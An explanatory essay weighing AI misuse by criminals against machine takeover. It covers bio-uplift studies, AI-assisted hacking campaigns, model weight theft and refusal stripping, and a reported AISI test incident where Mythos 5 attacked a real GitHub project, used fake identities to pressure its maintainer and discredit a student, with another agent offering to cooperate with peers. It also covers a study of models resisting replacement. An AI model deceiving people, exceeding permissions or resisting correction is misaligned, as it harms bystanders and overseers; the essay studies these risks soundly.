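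Suppose 3,000 molecular biologists could each end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist would shorten that period by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the period would be 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

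A superintelligence might be much more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos cites a 2008 survey in which researchers estimated a 5% chance that such a machine would kill a billion people by 2100. To be generous, he supposes a 5% chance every year that it ends civilisation, which is equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists. He argues that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than a deadly superintelligence, and will come sooner.

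The table applies his formula to three group sizes. The largest, 180,000, is his rough count of scientists who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

| People able to end civilisation | Even chance of lasting, with no machine | With a machine as dangerous as one person | With a machine that has a 5% chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 231,000 years | 173,000 years | 14 years |
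| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days less | 13 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes less | 3 years |

The argument works against the machine in the last column only if an enormous number of people can end civilisation. With 180,000 such people, even a very dangerous machine makes only a modest difference. With 3,000, the same machine cuts the even-chance figure from 231 years to 13. Sotos gives a similar example. In 2021 the world had 2,755 people and families worth at least $1 billion. If each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of paying for a plague that ended civilisation, the even-chance figure would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15% yearly chance instead, it would be 4.2 years. People who fear superintelligence likewise say that one very dangerous machine can outweigh thousands of people.

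Sotos also argues that there is what he calls a ceiling effect. If people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation in the next 20 years, no machine could add more than one percentage point. His 180,000 scientists would have about a 97% chance over that period, so a machine could add little to the danger. It could add far more in the case of his 3,000 biologists, who would have only about a 6% chance. The ceiling would also rise if people took his advice and protected themselves against engineered plagues, because a larger share of the remaining danger would then come from machines.

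It is unlikely that 180,000 people could make and spread a civilisation-ending disease. If they could, and each had posed a one-in-a-million risk every year since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching 2026. Knowing how to alter genes is a long way from being able to do this, and Aum Shinrikyo's scientists failed even with anthrax. Sotos admits that this part of his essay is speculative. He also counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential threat, although survivors might rebuild.

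He argues more convincingly that defence against disease is hard. A microbe can spread widely before anyone makes a vaccine, a medicine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe, and defenders must prepare for many diseases while an attacker chooses one. Defenders have far more scientists and money, and they developed Covid-19 vaccines within a year, but by then millions of people had died from a virus that kills only a small minority of those it infects.

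His recommendation doesn't depend on the large numbers. Making dangerous biology harder to misuse hinders both a murderer and a machine. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for someone to make billions of doses of a virus, and people could use that time to stop it.

### Can AI help a beginner make a biological weapon?

Sotos's argument is stronger if AI lets more people do advanced biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the most direct test of this, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they attempted tasks that resembled the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

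The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it, so AI made no detectable difference on that measure.

The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have had no effect or even made success less likely.

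If the estimate of 1.4 is right, the effect could multiply over several steps. In an invented example, a weapon takes five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each, so the chance of finishing is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of finishing rises to about 17%, more than five times as high. The trial found no such jump in completed work, but so few people finished in either group that it could have missed one.

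The trial shows that a chatbot from 2025 did not give ordinary beginners the skills of a virologist. It is weaker evidence about newer systems and almost no evidence about experts, who are more likely to succeed. Meanwhile, developers have become more worried. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions that July. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

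Helping a well-resourced group is different from increasing the number of people who can attack. A cult like Aum might benefit most, but few such groups exist, and their members can still quarrel or confess. In Sotos's terms, Anthropic's warning suggests that a small *N* may become more dangerous, but not that *N* has reached the thousands. One competent group could still cause a catastrophe, but neither the trial nor Anthropic's warning shows that it could cause extinction.

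### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also worry more about people than about machines, but they don't assume that thousands of people could end civilisation. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously over several decades while people stayed in charge. They expect AI to keep improving and people to keep deciding what it controls.

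Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Writers often place mice, humans and future machines on one scale of intelligence, but nobody knows how to measure such different minds that way. Narayanan and Kapoor also think an advanced AI system should be compared with a person using AI, not with a person who has no machines. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but would seem superintelligent to them because of their tools.

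In chess this comparison doesn't favor humanity much, because a human partner adds almost nothing to the best programs. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is important because a machine that could talk its supervisors into anything would be like the one in Wei Dai's fortress example, and their supervision would be of little use.

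*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, disputes six of their claims. It rejects the ideas that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" and that people can stay safe by controlling machines without giving them the right goals. The first criticism seems fair. A superintelligence may never exist, but people could compare one with humans field by field, without a single scale. If most fields became like chess, where machines beat the best players, pairing a human with a machine wouldn't let humans keep up.

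Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger depends on a machine's power, meaning its ability to change the world, and that a capable machine gets power only if people let it. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from such a machine, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. A company can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install switches that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

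They also expect companies to test a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything important. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned, so it will never run a factory, let alone turn the world into paperclips. A machine that pretended to be well behaved until it had enough power would pass these tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that researchers can look inside an AI system and use other AI systems to help detect lies.

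The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against part of this account. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks of AI to come mainly from its use, not its development, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in, and nobody had decided to trust them with access to Hugging Face. The break-in also supports their view to some extent, because people detected it and regained control of the agents. It doesn't show what would happen with a machine that could avoid detection.

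Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the doubt. Research can't resolve the risk of nuclear war in the same way, because it depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. The asteroid comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that people should worry less about misalignment. Astronomers responded to the 2% by watching the asteroid more closely, and a 2% chance of a disaster that killed everyone would justify much more than that.

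The two researchers worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, and they mention terrorism, cyberwarfare and attacks on democracy. But they expect the most common cases to be businesses that enrich themselves in ways that make society more unequal. They exclude military AI. Their essay therefore supports the view that people are a greater danger than machines, but it doesn't single out criminals.

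### Hackers with AI, and defenders with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to rely on AI models to refuse to help criminals. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They would put most of the defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they favour checking orders for synthetic DNA and other dangerous materials.

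In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made only a handful of important decisions in each attack.

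The attackers chose the targets and set up the system, so this was misuse, not loss of control. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published enough technical detail for anyone to check its account. Even if the account is accurate, the campaign was spying by a state that already had skilled hackers. It shows that a small team can attack more targets at once, but not that the team could do a new kind of harm.

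Ordinary criminals benefit too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one hacker had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms sometimes of more than $500,000. This is closer to what the 2012 commenter feared, because one person did work that would normally need a team. But in both cases Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts. Unlike an accomplice, who may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, an AI company has good reasons to report a customer to the police. A hacker who runs a freely available model on his own computer avoids this risk.

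Later models have needed less human help. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported on a simulated attack on a company's network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. No defenders tried to stop the attack, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The test showed that AI could take over a small, poorly protected network once inside. Many schools and hospitals have networks like that, but a well-guarded power company's network should be harder to take over.

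Narayanan and Kapoor returned to such attacks in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI would change the job market slowly but was much more worried about hacking and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption doesn't protect against crime, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain thousands of employees or satisfy a regulator before using a new tool. Their argument about misuse depends on whether each new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

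Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can gain the advantage over attackers in computer security. For years, programs that anyone can download have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws in software. Defenders have used these programs to great effect, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. If an AI system finds a flaw before criminals do, the owner can fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and they expect the change to AI to be rough as well.

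Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. A better tool for finding flaws would not have installed the patch that NHS organisations lacked when WannaCry struck. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for testing and repairs at hospitals, schools and power companies that can't afford good security. They acknowledge that the American government has been bad at this kind of ordinary work.

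Hackers with better tools could do a lot of damage and still be far from ending civilisation. Halving the world economy's output in 2017 would have required about 4,000 times the damage NotPetya did. Even that would meet Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation only if the loss lasted more than ten years. An attack that shut down a whole continent's electricity for months might kill a great many people, but nobody has come close to doing that. The evidence on hacking therefore strongly suggests that crime will increase, but it gives much less reason to expect a catastrophe.

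### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Several of these writers think that fear of superintelligence does harm by drawing attention away from real dangers. Love would rather people worried about climate change, weapons of mass destruction and the workers who will lose their jobs to machines. Sotos goes further and says that if work on superintelligence distracted people from biological weapons, the distraction would itself be an existential threat. In slides for a talk, Narayanan tells his audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

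Love suspects that the fear flatters people in the technology industry, who would rather think of themselves as deciding humanity's fate than as matching advertisements to online videos. He adds that it helps researchers raise money. He may be right about some of them, but that isn't evidence about whether the machines are dangerous. Hackers are a real danger even though security companies make money from fear of them.

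*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

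These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But they measured what people said after reading headlines, not how governments and laboratories divide their limited staff. A biologist who spends ten years on the control of superintelligent machines can't spend those years on vaccines. Which job is more useful depends on how likely each disaster is and how many people are already working to prevent it, so the charge of distraction can't settle which danger is greater.

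Better computer security hinders both a ransomware gang and an escaped AI agent, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against misuse would also protect people from misaligned machines.

The main disagreement is over who should have powerful AI. People who fear superintelligence generally want only a few closely watched organisations to have it, or nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor want it to be widely available, so that defenders everywhere can use it and no company or government becomes too strong. They admit that this would risk releasing an uncontrollable superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. They also think restrictions would gain little time, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

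## What if criminals use the machine, or the machine uses people?

The dangers from people and from machines can combine, though arguments over who should have powerful AI usually treat them as separate problems. Someone might build a dangerous machine on purpose, or steal a safe one and make it dangerous. A machine with the wrong goals might also get people to help achieve them.

### Building a dangerous machine on purpose

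Most AI safety research assumes that the builders mean well and make a mistake. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, asked who might build a malevolent machine deliberately. Computer security specialists regularly publish the weaknesses they find so that others can fix them, and Pistono and Yampolskiy thought AI safety needed the same practice. They left out of the paper any details that would help an attacker exploit weaknesses nobody could quickly fix.

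"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" lists eleven kinds of likely perpetrators, many of whom aren't criminals in the usual sense. Armies, governments and corporations might want to dominate their rivals, and "villains" might want to rule the world. Hackers want to steal or sabotage, and other criminals want a machine to take the risks and the blame for them. Doomsday cults, psychopaths who want a place in history and depressed people who want to die might all use a machine to kill. The last two kinds are people who deny the danger of AI and so ignore precautions, and unethical safety researchers who build something dangerous to protect their funding.

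A would-be dictator needs a machine that obeys him, so he faces the same technical problem as an honest developer, and if he fails, the machine may rule him too. A cult that wants everyone dead needs much less control, because a machine that escaped and killed people while pursuing some other goal would serve the cult just as well. The difficulty of giving machines the right goals therefore provides some protection against dictators but almost none against people who want to kill everyone.

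In The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy called deliberately dangerous AI the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because it could have all the accidental faults of an ordinary machine as well as its designer's malice. He thought a machine that became self-aware and rebelled was perhaps the least likely danger. His reasoning shows that a malicious project would be worse than an equally capable honest one, but malicious projects may not be as capable. By 2024, training a leading model cost about $100 million. Aum Shinrikyo could have paid that, but it would also have needed the chips and the engineers.

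Criminals would find it easier to start from a machine that somebody else had built than to build their own. Pistono and Yampolskiy worried about secret projects, which outsiders can't check, but they admitted that publishing the code for a safe system could help people turn it into a dangerous one. They didn't know how to prevent that.

### Stealing a model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that a tiny amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, so a thief could also remove its safeguards.

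Copying is quick. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, or eight bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could move them in

(8 × 10^12) ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. If the company limited traffic leaving those computers to 10 million bits a second, the theft would take more than nine days, which would give guards much longer to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this kind. Its security standard at that time was meant to stop most criminals, but it did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

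Outsiders can't easily check how well developers guard their weights, because companies keep many details of their defences secret. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even the US National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches. WannaCry used a tool that came from the NSA. Theft may not require a break-in. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

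A thief would still need computers to run the model. The makers of a human-level system could run 300 million copies of it, by Holden Karnofsky's figures. A gang with a thousandth of their computing power could run 300,000. A government could run far more than the gang, so the most dangerous thief would probably be a state.

### When the machine uses people

Pistono and Yampolskiy, like Karnofsky, imagine a machine that hires people through ordinary-looking companies. Nobody would have to know that the employer was a machine, because large companies already divide work so that few employees see all of it, and many never meet whoever is in charge.

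A machine that used people without telling them about its plot would remove one of the main limits on human crime, because an accomplice who doesn't know about a plot can't confess to it. It would also create a difficulty for the law. If a man tricks a courier into delivering a bomb, courts treat the man as the murderer and the courier as his innocent tool. If a machine tricks the courier instead, there may be no murderer to convict. The machine would have to get past banks that check who owns a company, though it could pay someone to sign the forms. All of this is hypothetical, but AI agents have already tried to deceive real people.

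In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to solve tasks such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the testers left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Across ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

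In the worst case, Mythos 5 had failed to solve the exercise by the intended route. It detected that one of the simulated machines regularly connected to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and mistakenly treated a project there as belonging to its target, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). It submitted malicious code to the project, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it.

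The maintainer refused. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned him about the code, and the agent used another false account to try to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said that human vigilance had narrowly prevented harm in several cases.

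The failure is only partly reassuring, because software can approach thousands of maintainers, while a human fraudster who fails with one may give up. If one maintainer in 200 gave in, 1,000 attempts would succeed about five times, unless the early victims warned the others. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

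Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs it broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed, so faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. The deception resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agent sought the maintainer's approval only as a means to an end, but it isn't evidence that the agent wanted power for its own purposes.

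Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae reports that inserting a warning about harm to real people before the attack began cut Mythos 5's rate from 83% to 13%. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real.

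In separate experiments, AISI found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person did not make it attack less often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, perhaps because the two teams gave different warnings at different points. Both sets of experiments suggest that the model was hard to stop once it had started. A criminal would value an accomplice that almost never stopped halfway through a crime, as human accomplices sometimes do when they lose their nerve.

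### The trade-off between takeover and misuse

AISI didn't want Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, so a machine that reliably did what its users wanted would have left the maintainer alone. But the same machine would help a criminal who wanted to deceive someone.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a future AI that surpasses people in virtually every mental ability and could dominate humanity if it tried. If its goals differ from human goals, instrumental convergence may lead it to take power. If it does what its operators want, they can use it to take power themselves, and the two philosophers doubt that anyone could be trusted with that much power. Reducing the first danger tends to increase the second, because operators need a machine that reliably obeys them to carry out a long plan such as running a dictatorship.

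They think people might avoid both disasters. A misaligned machine might not seek much power if its goal were limited, such as having fun tonight rather than maximising pleasure for ever. An aligned machine might refuse to harm outsiders because it served everyone's interests, not only its owner's. But whoever controlled the machine could retrain it to serve fewer people.

It also matters whether the machine adjusts when people's wishes change. Suppose a machine permanently adopts its owner's wishes as they stand on Monday. If he turns to crime on Tuesday, it won't help him, but he also can't correct it if he discovers that he gave it the wrong instructions. A machine that follows his latest wishes is easier to correct but also easier to misuse.

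The two dangers could also combine, if a machine were obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but nobody could control it afterwards.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several common alignment methods probably make misuse easier. One of these, learning from feedback, trains a model on scores from people or another AI system. This makes the model more helpful and honest, but clear, accurate answers also help a poisoner. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals.

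Another method is representation engineering. Researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, and strengthen it. The same technique can make the model dishonest. Ordinary customers can't use it because it requires access to the model's inner workings, but a thief with the weights could. A third aim of safety research is corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people correct its goals. If the wrong people gained control of a corrigible machine, they could change its goals and use it as a weapon.

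They expect less of a conflict from research on robustness, which means keeping a machine's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when users try to manipulate it. This research doesn't give users a new way to steer the machine, although a very stable machine with bad goals would be harder to fix. They also favour AI control, which uses limits and monitoring like those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but designed to work even if a system is acting against its operators. Above all, they want better governance.

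They call their conclusion speculative, and they examined only a few methods. They also accept that alignment may be worthwhile even if it increases misuse. That depends on how much each risk changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment cuts the chance of a machine takeover from 10% to 2% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 4%. The sum of the two falls from 11% to 6%. If alignment cut the chance of takeover only to 8%, the sum would rise to 12%.

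### Virtuous and subordinate machines

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested a similar trade-off on real models. They used constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written set of principles called a constitution. The model first answers a harmful request, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet. The same model or another one then criticises the answer and rewrites it to fit the constitution, and the researchers train the first model on the rewritten version.

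One constitution, based on Aristotle's ethics, described a "virtuous" agent that values honesty and justice, but also autonomy, dignity and the pursuit of excellence. Another drew on Aristotle's notorious account of natural slaves to describe a "subordinate" agent that accepts the goals humans set. A generic constitution, with instructions to be helpful and harmless, served for comparison.

To measure existential risk, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 779 statements on topics such as gaining power or avoiding human oversight. They also put larger models into realistic roles. In 50 scenarios, another AI system played someone who appeared to have authority and pressed the model to give up something, such as computing power or the freedom to act without approval. In 240 others, the model read office emails about a plan to replace or restrict it, and the researchers recorded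 whether it acted against the plan, whether by asking for reconsideration, by blackmail or by something in between. Separate tests measured whether the models would help with ordinary wrongdoing, such as harassment, cybercrime and making weapons.

The virtuous models did well at refusing to help with wrongdoing, but they gave the most answers that the researchers classed as an existential risk. The subordinate models gave the fewest such answers, but were the most willing to help with wrongdoing. The role-playing tests showed the same contrast. When the researchers gave a generically trained model further training in virtue, it became more inclined to seek independence. Further training in subordination made the model less inclined to seek independence but easier to misuse.

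The paper's title overstates these results. The models were far from superintelligent, and asking managers to reconsider a decision is far from taking over the world. Part of the result was also built in, because a constitution that promotes autonomy is likely to produce a model that objects to losing it. A different account of virtue might put more weight on humility. Del Pinal and colleagues themselves say that a virtuous superintelligence wouldn't necessarily harm people, but that people would no longer fully control their future. The finding about subordinate models is more useful for comparing criminals with machines, because it supports the worry that training a system to obey can also make it more useful to criminals.

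### One laboratory, two machines

Suppose a government puts a very capable AI system in charge of a virus laboratory. The table shows how an ideal version of each design would behave, though real models are less consistent.

| What happens | Subordinate machine | Virtuous machine |
|---|---|---|
| The director orders a virus that would kill millions | Makes it | Refuses |
| A thief with the director's password gives the same order | Makes it | Refuses |
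| The director rightly orders the machine to stop, and it agrees | Stops | Stops |
| The director rightly orders it to stop, but it wrongly believes its work will save millions | Stops | Argues, and may resist |

The safety of the subordinate machine depends on the director who gives it orders, while the virtuous machine is only as safe as its own judgement. A mistake by the virtuous machine could be harder to correct if it were powerful enough to prevent anyone from stopping it. But if the director released a virus that the subordinate machine had made, the virus would be just as hard to recall.

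A machine could instead refuse to make the virus but never resist being switched off. This would improve on both designs, because refusing an order takes much less power than defying a shutdown. The director could still switch the machine off and retrain it to obey him. To make that harder, the laboratory could let any one official stop the machine but require three to agree before anyone changed its goals. If each official independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be 1 in 8,000. The rule would do little good if all three took orders from the same dictator, and the machine would still have to accept shutdown reliably.

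### Measures against both dangers

Many precautions work against both people and machines, so we can take them without deciding which is worse. Guarding a model's weights keeps out thieves and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. The GitHub maintainer would have been right to refuse the malicious code whether it came from a criminal or an AI agent. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block forbidden actions during a test, which could catch a malicious tester as well as a disobedient model.

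Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add measures for governments, including slowing the race between companies and countries, requiring outside assessments before release, clarifying who pays for harm, and checking the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. They see no clear reason why any of these would reduce one danger by increasing the other. But they expect social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, which would allow no second try.

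Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It spreads power more widely, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, and lets independent researchers look for faults. But it also lets any criminal get a copy that nobody can withdraw, and makes it harder to ensure that people run the model safely.

Training machines to be more obedient presents the clearest choice between the two dangers. Obedient machines may be easier to correct, so people who most fear a machine takeover have reason to want them, even if they help some criminals. Anyone who worries more about how people will use machines has reason to prefer ones that sometimes refuse their owners.

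## How likely do forecasters think each danger is?

The likelihood of each disaster matters when choosing between obedient machines and machines that sometimes refuse. Neither disaster has happened, so the published probabilities are individual writers' judgements or the typical answers of groups.

### From 2020 to 2026

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known pair of figures in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong goals and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too low or too high. The risk could then be 3% to 30% for AI and 1% to 10% for pandemics, and because these ranges overlap, his ranking of the two is uncertain. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a blog post, calls estimates of 1% to 3.3% for biological threats a bit too high and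 says that people who give them seldom state the threat directly.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking machines by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about near-term events. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

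In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For engineered pathogens, Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports 1% from biorisk experts and 0.01% from superforecasters. Only seven of the biorisk experts answered the final survey. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI figures are now mainly of historical interest.

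Katja Grace has led a much larger survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the latest round, she and her colleagues invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024, and about 10% replied. They published the results in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3% because some researchers gave very high figures. The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

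The newest group forecasts are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 to imagine two futures. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

All group figures in the table are medians.

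| Date | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | None | 10% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 2120 | None | 3.3% |
| 2021, revised 2022 | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5%, then above 10% |
| 2022 | XPT | Extinction from AI | 2100 | None | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
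| 2022 | XPT | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | None | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| 2022 | XPT | Extinction from engineered pathogens | 2100 | None | Experts 1%, superforecasters 0.01% |
| 2022 | XPT | Engineered pathogens kill at least 10% of people | 2100 | None | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.8% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power from AI | None | None | 10% |
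| 2026 | Experts | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | Slow progress | 2% |
| 2026 | Experts | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% |
| 2026 | Experts | More than 10% of people die from any cause | 2100 | Rapid progress | 15% |
| 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |

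The 2026 experts' figures for an AI catastrophe are lower than the 12% from 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Different people answered, and each new figure assumes a particular future. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and treats every other future as slow. The combined chance of a catastrophe is then

(25% × 10%) + (75% × 2%) = 4%

Someone sure of rapid progress would get 10% from the same forecasts, so much of the disagreement about danger may be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

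John Sotos argues that a machine can add little danger if people are already almost certain to destroy civilisation. But the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at only 15% with rapid progress, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. On those figures, a machine could add a great deal of danger.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's estimate is easier to argue with than most because he shows how he reached it. He gave each of the six premises in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

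| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build machines that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks, and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the machines seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
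| They permanently take power from nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Changing one premise changes the result in the same proportion. Someone who thinks that safe machines will very probably be harder to build might raise the third premise from 40% to 80%, which doubles the result to about 10%. Lowering it to 10% gives 1.3%. The progress of AI since 2021 has made the first premise look more likely, but even complete certainty about it would raise the result only to 7.9%. The difficulty of building safe machines and people's ability to stop the unsafe ones matter more.

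Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got answers from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He later raised it to more than 10%, which was still within the 1% to 40% range he had already considered plausible.

Splitting an argument into steps can make the estimated risk too low. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the result. They may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If machines had already done $1 trillion of damage and people still hadn't stopped them, 40% might be too low an estimate for a complete takeover. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to his own numbers. He also noted that his estimate might be biased upward, since most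 of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

His estimate covers disasters caused by AI that acts against everyone's wishes, but not those in which obedient AI gives too much power to the wrong people, such as dictators or terrorists.

### Why the rows do not line up

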